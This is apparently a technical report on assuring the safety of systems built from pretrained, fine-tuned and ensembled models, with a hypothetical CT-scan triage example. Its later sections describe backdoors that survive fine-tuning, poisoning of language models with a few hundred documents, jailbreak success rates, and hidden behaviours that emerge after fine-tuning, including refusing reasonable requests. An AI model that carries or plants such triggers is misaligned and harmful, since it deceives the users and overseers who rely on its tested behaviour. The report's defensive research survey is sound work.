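# Safety assurance for AI systems built from pretrained models and ensembles

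## Background: safety assurance and the reuse of AI models

Safety assurance means using evidence to justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers developed the practice for aircraft, railways, nuclear plants and medical devices, where a failure can kill people. They now also have to apply it to systems that contain trained models, often ones that the system's builder did not train from scratch. For instance, a medical software company may take a large image model that another firm built for general purposes, train it further on CT scans, and run it alongside two similar models in the hope that one will detect what another misses. The other firm tested the original model for its own purposes, so it is not obvious how far those tests support the safety of the finished product, or what the company has to test or prove again.

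### What counts as safe

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), written by an expert committee, adapts its definitions of harm, risk and safety from an international standards guide. Harm is injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. A system is safe, though not free of risk, when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that context. For example, the same aircraft faces different limits in commercial and military service.

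Critical subsystems in established industries may have to achieve failure rates below 10⁻⁹. By contrast, the committee considers an image classifier excellent if it gets 5% of the pictures wrong on ImageNet, a standard test made of labelled photographs. These figures are not strictly comparable, since an error on one image does not necessarily make the whole system fail. Even so, the committee considers the gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone. If that is right, more training cannot by itself achieve such low failure rates, and the rest of the system has to prevent the model's mistakes from causing failures.

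### Why a model alone cannot be safe

The same product can be safe in one place and dangerous in another. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers limit the force it can exert and pay special attention to the control software. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important precaution may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach it. The robot has different operating conditions in the two places, meaning the environment, users and inputs for which a system is meant to be safe.

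McDermid and colleagues use "downstream" for safety work on a system in its place of use, and "upstream" for a developer's work on a general model before anyone has decided what it is for. The automotive standard ISO 26262 already allows car makers to assess a part ahead of its use, as a "safety element out of context". The three authors have found this difficult in practice. One of them advised on a flat electric motor that a manufacturer might fit at each front wheel and on the rear axle, or at the rear only. Covering the possible arrangements was more complex than analysing an actual design. The motor had only a handful of arrangements, whereas nobody could list all the possible uses of a general-purpose image or language model.

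The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare the search for a model that nobody can misuse to the search for a computer that nobody can use for bad things, as the Berkman Klein Center's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) reports. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some protective measures do belong in the model and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The two positions are compatible for assurance. A developer can change a model to give fewer dangerous answers and use that change as evidence, but the safety claim it has to support is still about a system in use.

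Reused software had caused a major failure before machine learning was common. On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the unit that measured the rocket's attitude and movement, whose software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine converted a value that depended on horizontal velocity and had a limit that the value could not exceed on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, so the value went over the limit and the unit shut down. The backup could not take over because it had identical hardware and software and had failed for the same reason about 0.05 seconds earlier.

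The software had worked well on Ariane 4, but only for that rocket's trajectory, and no one had put the Ariane 5 trajectory into the unit's specification or tests. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board saw "a definite risk" in assuming that earlier use had validated such equipment. It also found that the designers had provided the backup to handle random hardware faults, not a design error that both copies shared.

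### How a safety case works

A safety case is an engineer's structured argument, with its evidence and assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define three of its parts in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of an object. Evidence is an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes facts people can trust. The argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that the argument holds only while its assumptions and context hold.

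Their worked example starts with the requirement that a self-driving car stop at stop signs and derives a requirement for one component, a trained model that finds objects in camera images. The engineers begin with the hazard that the car misses a sign and enters a junction at speed. They decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They divide this by the number of signs the car should meet in that distance to get the tolerable chance of missing any single sign. The camera captures many frames of each sign, so the engineers work out in how many of them the model must detect it. They then use the car's top speed and worst-case braking to calculate how early the detection must come. The resulting requirement is that the model detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres.

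Almost every step relies on a fact about the car or the road. If a manufacturer puts the same detector into a faster vehicle, or one with a slower camera, 95% of frames may no longer be enough, even though the network has not changed. The evidence also depends on assumptions. In the example, the available pictures come from Germany and from a different camera, while the car will drive in Britain, so the team has to remove signs that do not exist on British roads and argue that the two cameras perform alike.

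### Pretrained models, fine-tuning and ensembles

A pretrained model, or base model, is a model that someone has already trained, usually for broad purposes, and that a developer uses as a starting point. For example, one company can train a language model to predict the next word in text from a large part of the internet, and other companies can turn that model into a legal search tool or a customer-service assistant.

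Transfer learning means reusing all or part of a model in another task or domain. In *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) mention that parts of a face-recognition network used for logging people in could help to detect tiredness in a machine operator. This works because the early layers of such a network detect features like eyes and noses, and the last layers use those features to produce an answer. A developer can keep the early layers and train only new final ones.

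Fine-tuning, the usual form of transfer learning today, trains a pretrained model further on data for a particular use to produce an adapted model. In the self-driving example, the team could take a network from an autonomous truck's perception system and train it further on scenes for the car.

An ensemble is a set of models that process the same input and whose outputs the system combines into one. For example, three networks might each label the same photograph of a road sign, and the system would use the majority label. If one model in a car finds objects and a second classifies them, the two are not an ensemble because they do different jobs.

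Such reuse is common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and found family trees of fine-tuned descendants that vary widely in size. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) studied downloads from the platform and found that models derived by supervised fine-tuning accounted for 21% of them, and models derived by continued pretraining (further broad training) for another 16%.

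### The lifecycle of a trained component

Ashmore and colleagues organise the assurance of machine learning around four stages in the life of a model:

1. Data management. The team collects, labels and cleans data, adds artificial examples where real ones are scarce, and keeps one set apart for verification.
2. Model learning. The team chooses a type of model, trains it and tunes its settings. Transfer learning belongs to this stage.
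3. Model verification. The team checks the trained model against its requirements on data it has not seen, by tests and sometimes by mathematical proof. If the model falls short, work returns to an earlier stage.
4. Model deployment. The team builds the verified model into the wider system, monitors it in operation and updates it.

The survey also lists the properties that the product of each stage should have. A model should be performant, meaning it does well on measures relevant to the deployed system; robust, meaning it copes with inputs unlike its training data; and interpretable, so that people can analyse its outputs. It should also be reusable, meaning that the model or its components can serve in systems they were not originally intended for. Ashmore and colleagues compare this with the reuse of ordinary software components, and they allow that a model's assurance evidence might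 be reused with it, provided that the assumptions behind the evidence also hold in the new domain.

That proviso raises two problems that the survey leaves open. The first is how to measure whether two operating contexts are similar. Images consist of so many numbers that simple distances between them mean little; the National Academies committee notes that, in raw pixels, every input lies quite far from every other. Common sense is not a reliable substitute either, because two hospitals can produce the same kind of image but treat different patients. The committee describes this as a frequent problem with medical imaging systems. Developers train a system on data from a university hospital, another hospital with many military veterans or rural patients adopts it, and errors increase because cases that were rare in training have become common.

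The other open problem is how to ensure that an existing model has no faults, since transfer learning can carry them into the new system. A cautious buyer of ordinary software might ask to rebuild the component and inspect each step. According to the survey, however, the learning process of a complex network is rarely easy to reproduce.

A team that starts from a pretrained model therefore enters the lifecycle in the middle. Somebody else has done the original data management and most of the model learning, and the team may know little about either. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that model cards, the descriptions that accompany shared models, tend to get shorter and are more often generated automatically as one model is derived from another. Ashmore and colleagues list three methods that support reusability: choosing types of model that are suited to reuse, transfer learning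 itself, and public collections of models. All three help a team reuse a model, but none is a way to check whether the old evidence still applies.

The survey became the starting point for AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York for building the safety case of a machine-learning component. Paterson and colleagues describe six stages: safety assurance scoping, requirements assurance, data management assurance, model learning assurance, model verification assurance and model deployment assurance. The first two, which have no counterpart among the four lifecycle stages, link the component to the hazards of its system before data collection begins.

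AMLAS mainly covers conventional models such as image classifiers and leaves out large language models. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to models that learn by trial and error. AMLAS does more to help developers record their judgement about reusing a model than to help them test it. In the self-driving example, the team justifies reusing the truck's network by stating its belief that driving scenes look similar enough from both vehicles. Stating this belief is useful because a reviewer can then challenge it, but the team still has no measure of similarity, so verification has to catch the mistake if the belief is wrong.

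### A running example: flagging dangerous CT scans

Suppose a hospital wants software to flag CT scans that show a dangerous condition, so that radiologists look at those scans first. The hospital buys three base models, fine-tunes them separately on its own scans, and runs all three on every new scan. In this hypothetical example, each fine-tuned model misses 5% of the scans that show the condition.

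In January, the FDA (2026), the US regulator of medical devices, cleared a product from the company Aidoc that flags eleven conditions in CT scans of the body. Aidoc fine-tuned the product's algorithm from a foundation model, another name for a large pretrained model. Its study used 280 scans for each condition to measure sensitivity, the share of true cases that the software catches. Sensitivity ranged from 94% for obstructive kidney stones to 99.3% for spleen injury. The study included only 150 kidney-stone cases, so the 95% confidence interval around the 94% figure runs from 88.9% to 97.2%.

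According to the FDA clearance document, the product does not remove scans from the normal reading queue or move them down it, and clinicians still view the full images. A patient whose kidney stone the software misses therefore waits as long as before. If a hospital instead let the software move unflagged scans to the back of the queue, some very ill patients would wait longer, even with the same miss rate.

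In the invented hospital, the case for relying on the three models rests on three inferences, each of which sounds reasonable.

- From a sound base model to a sound adapted one. The sellers tested their base models and found them good. But fine-tuning has since changed those models, and the hospital's scanners and patients are not the ones in the sellers' tests.
- From several good models to a safer group. Three models ought to miss fewer dangerous scans than one. How many fewer depends on joint failures, meaning scans on which two or more of the models fail together, and the 5% figures contain no information about those.
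- From a better new version to a safer system. One seller releases an improved base model, and the hospital fine-tunes it and swaps it in. The replacement may miss fewer scans overall and still miss some that the old version caught. The hospital may not even get to choose the moment: Lee and colleagues note that outside suppliers can update proprietary language models without notice, so that the configuration in the safety case is no longer the one in use.

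## Choosing a pretrained model

The hospital in the running example has to choose its three base models from a very large supply. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted 2.67 million public models on Hugging Face in February 2026. Developers can test only a handful of these, so they start with facts that are quick to look up. The licence must permit the intended use, the model must fit on the available hardware, and each prediction must be affordable. Developers then compare the remaining models' scores on benchmarks (shared standard tests), estimate how well each model will transfer to the new task, or choose the models that other people use.

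### Popularity, transfer estimates and requirements

Hugging Face lets users sort models by downloads or likes. To test whether popular models perform better, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hubs and Beyond*, evaluated the 500 most downloaded models that label a text as positive, negative or neutral. The correlation between popularity and performance never exceeded 0.27, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. After the researchers fine-tuned all 500 models on the same data, the more popular ones did slightly worse on most texts. One model was built for German and, unsurprisingly, ranked only 266th by its score on a set of English tweets, yet it ranked 12th by downloads.

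Transfer estimates predict how well a pretrained model would perform after fine-tuning. The developer runs some labelled examples of the new task through each candidate, without training anything, and calculates the estimate from the network's internal features. *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025) examined six such methods on the image-classification benchmark normally used to evaluate them. The best method's rankings had an average correlation of 0.57 with the true rankings, while a fixed list that ranked the models in the same order for every task achieved 0.91. The list did well because the benchmark mixed large and small versions of the same networks, and the large ones nearly always performed better. Once the researchers removed the oversized versions, none of the methods was reliable across datasets.

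Buyers usually need help with the harder choice between different models of similar size. *Benchmarking Transferability* (2025) also reports that transferability estimates can be unreliable when the candidates were not pretrained on a large general image collection like ImageNet. The hospital may well be comparing medical models of this kind.

Even a perfect estimate would only identify the model with the highest expected accuracy, whereas a safety requirement comes from the system's hazards, as in the stop-sign example. The National Academies committee describes a component's accuracy target as a trade-off between the cost of collecting data, the resulting error rate, and the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the design. It also wants much lower error rates in scenarios where mistakes do more harm, but a benchmark average doesn't show how error rates differ between scenarios. A model's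 size and cost can also affect safety, but only through their effect on the system. For example, a network too large to process every camera frame in time would invalidate the stop-sign calculation.

### Why the more accurate model can be the worse choice

Suppose the hospital tests two candidates on 2,000 scans, of which 100 show the dangerous condition. It decides that one missed case does as much harm as 20 false alarms. The figures below are invented.

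| Model | Missed cases (of 100) | False alarms (of 1,900) | Accuracy | Total harm, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 97% | 820 |
| B | 5 | 115 | 94% | 215 |
| Flags nothing | 100 | 0 | 95% | 2,000 |

Model A is more accurate than model B but does almost four times as much harm. A program that never flags anything is also more accurate than model B. The ranking does not depend much on the figure of 20, since B is the better choice whenever a miss is more than about 2.7 times as harmful as a false alarm.

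Real medical models show the same pattern. *Development and interpretability of a machine learning-derived model* reports on models for detecting hidden prostate cancer in patients diagnosed with benign enlargement. One of them, a logistic regression, classified 95.3% of the test patients correctly but detected only about 60% of the cancers. A support vector machine had the same accuracy, but it was worse at ranking patients by risk. Given one randomly chosen patient with cancer and one without, the logistic regression gives the cancer patient the higher score about 95% of the time, and the support vector machine only about 80%.

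Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer chooses the cut-off above which the system raises an alarm. Model A might catch many more cases with a lower cut-off. Ashmore and colleagues recommend comparing models over the whole range of cut-offs, using either a curve that plots true alarms against false ones or cost curves that weight the two kinds of error by their importance in use. The hospital's clinicians should settle those weights before they see any scores, or they may be tempted to choose weights favouring a model they already like.

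### The best of many looks better than it is

Now suppose the hospital tests 20 models on 500 cases each, and all 20 have a true accuracy of 90%. Their measured accuracies will differ by chance, with a standard error (the typical size of the deviation) of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) = 0.0134, or 1.34 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the highest measured accuracy will be about 92.5%.

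This matters when a model must pass a threshold. If the hospital requires 92%, a single model of this kind would pass by luck about 8% of the time. With 20 such models and independent results, at least one would pass about 80% of the time, although none of them actually meets the requirement.

In practice the models usually face the same 500 cases and tend to fail on the same difficult ones, so their scores rise and fall together and the winner's score gains less from chance. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the winner should score about 91.8%. But a developer cannot assume that similar models have highly correlated scores. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) studied five versions of one language model on two tests. The correlation was 0.90 across all the individual questions, but 0.46 for the average of the two test scores,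 the kind of figure that leaderboards rank by. The smaller test had 9% of the questions but caused 91% of the chance variation in the average.

Sellers often select among variants of a model before buyers see any results. Yang and Chen recount that before one release, Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a platform where people vote between two answers, then published the best. In a simulation of such a platform, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. Yang and Chen also examined 394 pairs of neighbours on a public ranking of language models. In 391 of them, the higher model's lead could easily have been chance, even before accounting for hidden selection. A leaderboard is reasonable for drawing up a shortlist, but its ranking is a poor reason to choose the first model over the second.

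The remedy is to test the chosen model once on a fresh test set. The luck that helped it win does not carry over to new cases, so in the example its expected score falls back to 90%. If it fails and the team tries the runner-up on the same cases, the team is now using those cases to choose a model and needs more new data. The National Academies committee wants a separate verification team to collect its own data, which also makes it harder for developers to peek at the test cases.

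New cases must also come from new patients. *Smart Technologies in the Management of Metabolic Syndrome and Oral Health*, a medical review, mentions a dataset of 37,999 pairs of visits by 17,182 people. If developers split such data by visit, the same person can appear in both the training set and the test set, and the model can score well by recognising patients from its training data.

### When the model has already seen the test

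A pretrained model's training data may have included test cases, or close relatives of them, so a good score may reflect the model recalling them. The buyer cannot fix this problem, called test-data contamination, by splitting data carefully. A developer with access to the training data can search them for test cases. Most buyers have no such access and can only trust the seller on this point, as *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English language models, remarks about models with closed data.

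*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a way for outsiders to detect some benchmark contamination. The researchers gave a base model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it answered. They checked whether the extra text contained other questions from the same benchmark. They counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced it in full, along with any answer options and the reference answer. They tried this with four public base models on 20 benchmarks.

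Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and copied a spelling mistake from one of the official solutions. It also reproduced 85% of a science quiz and 80% of a set of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of the science quiz. Marking every leaked question as wrong lowered ERNIE's average from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first place to last, while DeepSeek's average fell only from 78.0 to 76.5.

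The adjusted figures could understate or overstate ERNIE's true accuracy. Marking all the leaked problems wrong is too harsh, because ERNIE might have solved many of them without having seen them. But the matching rule misses paraphrases, and a model may have learned from a question even if it does not recite it. The method can therefore show that a test leaked, but not that it was new to the model.

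To measure how exposure to a test's answers affects a model's score, researchers have to control which answers the model sees. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible values to fill in. Only one value made the program work correctly, and nothing in the task revealed which. Singh fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, and compared them on every task. The models scored about 25% on tasks whose answers they hadn't seen, the same as guessing. Seeing the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the type of task. Rewording the tasks barely changed this gain (3.2 to 10.3 points), while changing their structure reduced it to 2.8 to 5.6 points.

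These tasks were impossible to solve except by recall or luck, so it would be wrong to subtract Singh's figures from a real benchmark score. But they show that a developer cannot clean a leaked test by paraphrasing it. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) used real tests, mixing three copies of six benchmarks into a model's fine-tuning data. The model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, against 42.5% with a similar amount of clean data and 61.2% with 1.2 million clean examples. Fewer than 4,000 leaked examples therefore produced more than half the gain that came from 1.2 million clean ones.

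A recent test is less likely to be contaminated than an old one, but *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that it can still be contaminated, because contamination includes overlap in meaning as well as exact copies. The hospital is in a better position than most buyers because it can test the model on scans taken after the seller finished training. Those scans cannot have been in the training data, although earlier scans of the same patients might have been.

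### Model cards, inventories and signatures

A buyer who cannot see the training data has to rely on what the publisher supplies. Four kinds of record are common.

| Record | What a buyer can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | The publisher's account of the model's purpose, training, test results and limitations | Whether the account is right, and how the model performs in the buyer's conditions |
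| Data documentation | Where the data came from and how people collected and labelled them | Whether the account is complete, and often whether a given test case is among the data |
| Component inventory (AI bill of materials) | Which base model, datasets, licences and software went into the product, in a form that a computer can read | How well any of these parts works, and what the publisher left out |
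| Digital signature | Who published the file, and that nobody has altered it since | Whether the model is accurate or safe |

Much of this information is missing in practice. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a public tool to generate inventories for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average inventory scored 54 out of 100 for completeness. About 73% of the inventories listed a licence, 39% a dataset, 17% any technical limitations, and 10% a safety risk assessment. Almost every inventory had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

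Some of the gaps may be the tool's errors. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, which suggests that it fails to recognise such statements. Kadasi and colleagues instead had four people read the model cards of the 500 models they studied. They still found that 96% of the cards gave no information about bias, risks and limitations, and that only about 15% disclosed the training data. About 88% of the publishers overstated their model's performance, so it is worth repeating a publisher's tests before relying on the results.

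Documentation is at least a rough sign of care. According to Erfan and colleagues, 49% of the models that listed both a research paper and a dataset also listed limitations, compared with 7% of those that listed neither. Wu and colleagues compared models by downloads and found that popular ones had longer model cards, with a median of 451 words against 234 for unpopular ones. A long card can still omit a fact the hospital needs, such as which scanners produced the training images.

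Signatures are more precise, but buyers can easily assume they prove more than they do. The publisher calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and signs it with a key. The user recalculates the hash and checks the signature to confirm that nobody tampered with the file on the way, as *Sentry* (2025) explains. The signed model can still be bad, and may even contain a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs with a particular trigger). A signature also does not record which site delivered the file, a gap that *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) tries to fill. Finally, a signature helps only if someone checks it. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes enforcement on the download side as still manual.

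The signed file is often not the one people run. Many users download a compressed version, which stores each weight with fewer bits and usually comes from a third party. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of compressed versions and found that none recorded enough for an outsider to rebuild the file and check that it came from the original. In a trial on four repositories, the published information was not enough to reproduce any of the compressed files of the main type tested. Once the researchers supplied two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly. Publishers could therefore fix much of this problem by recording a few more details. Until they do, the hospital should test the compressed file it will use, because the original is a different file.

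### Downloaded weights or a provider's interface

If the hospital downloads a model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, it can keep the file unchanged, record its hash, and repeat a test on the same model years later. It can also look inside the network and attempt mathematical proofs, which need the weights. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) describes organisations that load public models without knowing how the publisher fine-tuned them, and must then decide whether to release, withhold or patch them. With the weights, such an organisation can attach a small correction and remove it if it does more harm than good.

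A developer can have a pretrained model's weights without knowing what data it was trained on. For example, anyone could download ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, but it took a special probe to find out how many test questions it had picked up in training.

Through a provider's interface, the hospital can only send inputs and read outputs, which is enough to measure error rates. The provider can also fix a fault for all its customers at once, whereas the owner of a frozen file has to find and fix faults itself. But the hospital cannot calculate a hash of the model or examine the network. It may not be able to run the contamination probe either, because the researchers had to switch off the rules that normally end an answer, and a provider doesn't have to allow that. Each test also sends the hospital's cases to the provider, which may train the next version on them unless the contract forbids it.

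A provider may also update the model without notice, so the hospital can negotiate for a fixed version and for notice before the provider withdraws it. The hospital would still be relying on the provider's promise that the model hasn't changed, whereas it could check a downloaded file by comparing hashes.

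## What an adapted model inherits and what it loses

The hospital first inferred that because the base model was sound, the adapted model was too. A common argument for this inference is that the seller assured the base model and the hospital changed it only slightly, so the adapted model is also safe.

That argument depends on three unstated assumptions. The seller must have tested for something close to the hospital's use, which general benchmarks rarely cover. The adaptation must make only a small change to the model's behaviour, not just to its weights. The base model must also be free of hidden faults, because a small adaptation will leave them in place. A smaller adaptation can therefore weaken the argument as well as strengthen it, since it may preserve more of the base model's good behaviour but also preserves more of its faults.

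### What fine-tuning alters

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights. The lightest kind of fine-tuning trains only a new last layer and leaves the rest of the network unchanged, or frozen. The adapted model then computes g(h(x)) for a scan x, where h is the frozen part and g is the new layer. If h converts two scans into the same numbers, g must give both the same answer, however long the hospital trains it, so the adapted model inherits exactly h's inability to distinguish them. For example, if the base model's internal features are identical for a small bleed and for healthy tissue, no new last layer can tell the two apart.

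Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, so it can repair a blind spot of this kind, but it can also damage anything the base model did well.

Many developers adapt models with a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. They freeze a layer's weight matrix W and train two thin matrices, A and B, so that the layer uses W + AB. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If A has 8 columns and B has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 weights, or about 0.4% as many. The developer can store A and B separately and remove them to get the original model back. But while they are attached, every input to the layer passes through them, so they can affect any answer the model gives.

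### Why a small change can have a large effect

A unit in a neural network might have 10,000 inputs, each either 1 or −1, which it multiplies by 10,000 weights and adds up. If fine-tuning moves every weight by 0.001 in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel out, and the total typically moves by 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1. If every change has the same sign as its input, the total moves by 0.001 × 10,000 = 10. Training tends to produce changes that add up like this, because each step moves the weights in the direction that most changes the result for the training example. The output can therefore change a lot for inputs that resemble the training data and hardly at all for most others.

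Experiments on language models confirm that training very few parameters can substantially change how safely a model behaves. *NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with 1,000 prompts written to get around their safety training. On average, 44.5% of the prompts obtained a harmful answer, a measure called the attack success rate. The researchers reduced this rate to 1.1% by training an average of only 0.4 million parameters per model, in models that average 7.6 billion. These results don't rule out that an equally small change could make a model less safe.

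A fine-tuned model's closeness to its base is also not a reliable sign that it has kept the base's safety. Han and Takahashi compared public fine-tuned models with their bases on a direction in the network's internal activity associated with refusing harmful requests. In some models this direction had barely moved, yet their behaviour had become much worse. One of them, a coding model, lost 13.8 points on an average of four measures: safety, resistance to misuse for cyberattacks, willingness to answer harmless questions, and general ability.

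Behavioural tests can miss a rare change too. Suppose an adapted model differs from its base on one scan in 10,000. A test on 500 randomly chosen scans has about a 5% chance of including any of these. If the affected scans are the ones showing a rare condition, the model could be useless for that condition and still pass the test.

### Shortcuts and adversarial inputs

A model can learn to rely on a feature that merely accompanies the right answer in its training data. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that always associates cows with grass. They call such weaknesses "natural Trojans" because an attacker may be able to exploit them in the same way as a planted fault. Their report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, concludes a research programme by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency.

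Suppose that most seriously ill patients in the seller's data came through an emergency department with its own scanner. The base model may then have learned to recognise the scanner as well as the disease. If the hospital's patients follow the same pattern, fine-tuning will not penalise this shortcut, and a test set from the same hospital will not expose it. To detect it, the hospital needs cases that break the pattern, such as ill patients scanned on the ordinary machine and healthy ones scanned in the emergency department.

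Adversarial inputs are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model fail. The single-unit arithmetic applies here too, with many tiny changes to the pixels instead of the weights. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) addresses attackers who prepare such images on a public base model and then use them against models others have built on it. For language models, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, found that adversarial prompts prepared on a base model worked better on models derived from it than on models from other bases.

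Keeping the adapted weights secret therefore protects a developer less than it may seem to, as long as the base model is public. Inherited weaknesses are also a reason to expect shared errors when several models in an ensemble have a common base. The hospital can at least use published research on the base model's weaknesses to decide what to test for in the adapted one.

### Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

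Shortcuts arise by accident, but an attacker plants a backdoor deliberately and tries to hide it. *BadNets* (2017) was an early demonstration of the risk for downloaded models. The researchers trained detectors to recognise American traffic signs, using a dataset of 8,612 images, and planted backdoors triggered by a small sticker on the sign. The backdoored detectors labelled more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. On ordinary images their average accuracy was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a detector without a backdoor, so normal testing would have given little or no warning. The researchers also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and a backdoored detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

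They then tested whether a backdoor could survive transfer to a new task, this time using a detector that gave a random wrong label when the trigger was present. Playing the part of an unsuspecting buyer, they kept the layers that extract features and retrained the last three layers on clean images of Swedish signs, which have five categories instead of three. For comparison, they did the same with a detector that had no backdoor.

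| Swedish model built from | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest American model | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored American model | 74.9% | 61.6% |

The trigger sticker lowered the accuracy of the model without the backdoor by 2.5 points, perhaps because it covers part of the sign, and that of the backdoored model by 13.3 points. The backdoor had survived even though the buyer's own data were entirely clean. It was much weaker than in the American model, which had classified only 1.3% of signs with the trigger correctly. The backdoored model was slightly more accurate on ordinary signs, so a buyer who chose by accuracy would have picked it.

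People with no connection to a model's seller can attack it by adding harmful examples to the huge collections of public text and images that base models learn from. This is called data poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, to find out how many poisoned documents it takes to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. In the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

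The number of poisoned examples turned out to matter much more than their share of the data, so the buyer of a large model cannot count on clean data to dilute the poison. Souly and colleagues found the same when they poisoned fine-tuning data and varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The poisoned models still behaved normally without the trigger, and their scores on standard tests hardly changed. A hospital that fine-tunes on data from an outside contractor could therefore acquire a backdoor from that data, even if its base model is clean.

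Backdoors that trigger behaviour more complex than gibberish may need more poisoned examples. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoors, by amounts that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the full safety training that commercial models normally receive.

Some hidden behaviours appear only after the buyer adapts the model. *Watch your steps* (2025) describes base models that seem harmless and useful but start to misbehave after a user fine-tunes them on harmless data. They could produce unrequested advertising, refuse reasonable requests, or comply with harmful ones. In *All-in-One* (2026), how often a hidden behaviour appeared depended on the buyer's data. It appeared in 93% to 95% of tests after ordinary fine-tuning on one public text collection. With a collection of programming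 examples, the rate never rose above 14% and then fell to zero.

For a buyer, this is worse than a backdoor that was active all along, because even a perfect test of the base model's behaviour would miss a fault that shows only after fine-tuning. The hospital has to look for it after fine-tuning, and again whenever it repeats the fine-tuning with different data.

### How well detection works

The IARPA programme concentrated on models that had already been trained, since buyers often cannot see the training data. Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters. It is fast and works best on small models when the inspector has reference models for comparison, but in large networks the signs of tampering become too faint. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input pattern that makes the model misbehave. It was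 arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions, but it needs much more computing power. Adapting methods from images to text took the teams a lot of extra work and often failed. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods obsolete for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

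Newer detectors perform well in their own tests. *EntropyScan* (2026) examined 96 backdoored and 96 clean models that process both images and text. It found about 97% of the backdoored models and raised no false alarms. But with only 96 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. If one public model in 1,000 had a backdoor, a 3% rate would produce about 30 false alarms for every backdoored model found.

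A detector can also find nothing because it was designed for a different kind of backdoor. An older method that *EntropyScan* used for comparison detected one type of attack perfectly and another not at all. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a detector based on changes in a model's refusals failed to find backdoors that made models choose the wrong category, because these backdoors did not affect refusals. *LoRAScan* (2026) found that a rival method was good at detecting backdoors that cause refusals, which tend to use predictable phrases, but poor at detecting ones that cause harmful or negative answers. The hospital's model classifies scans, so a detector shown to work only on chatbots would be of little use to the hospital.

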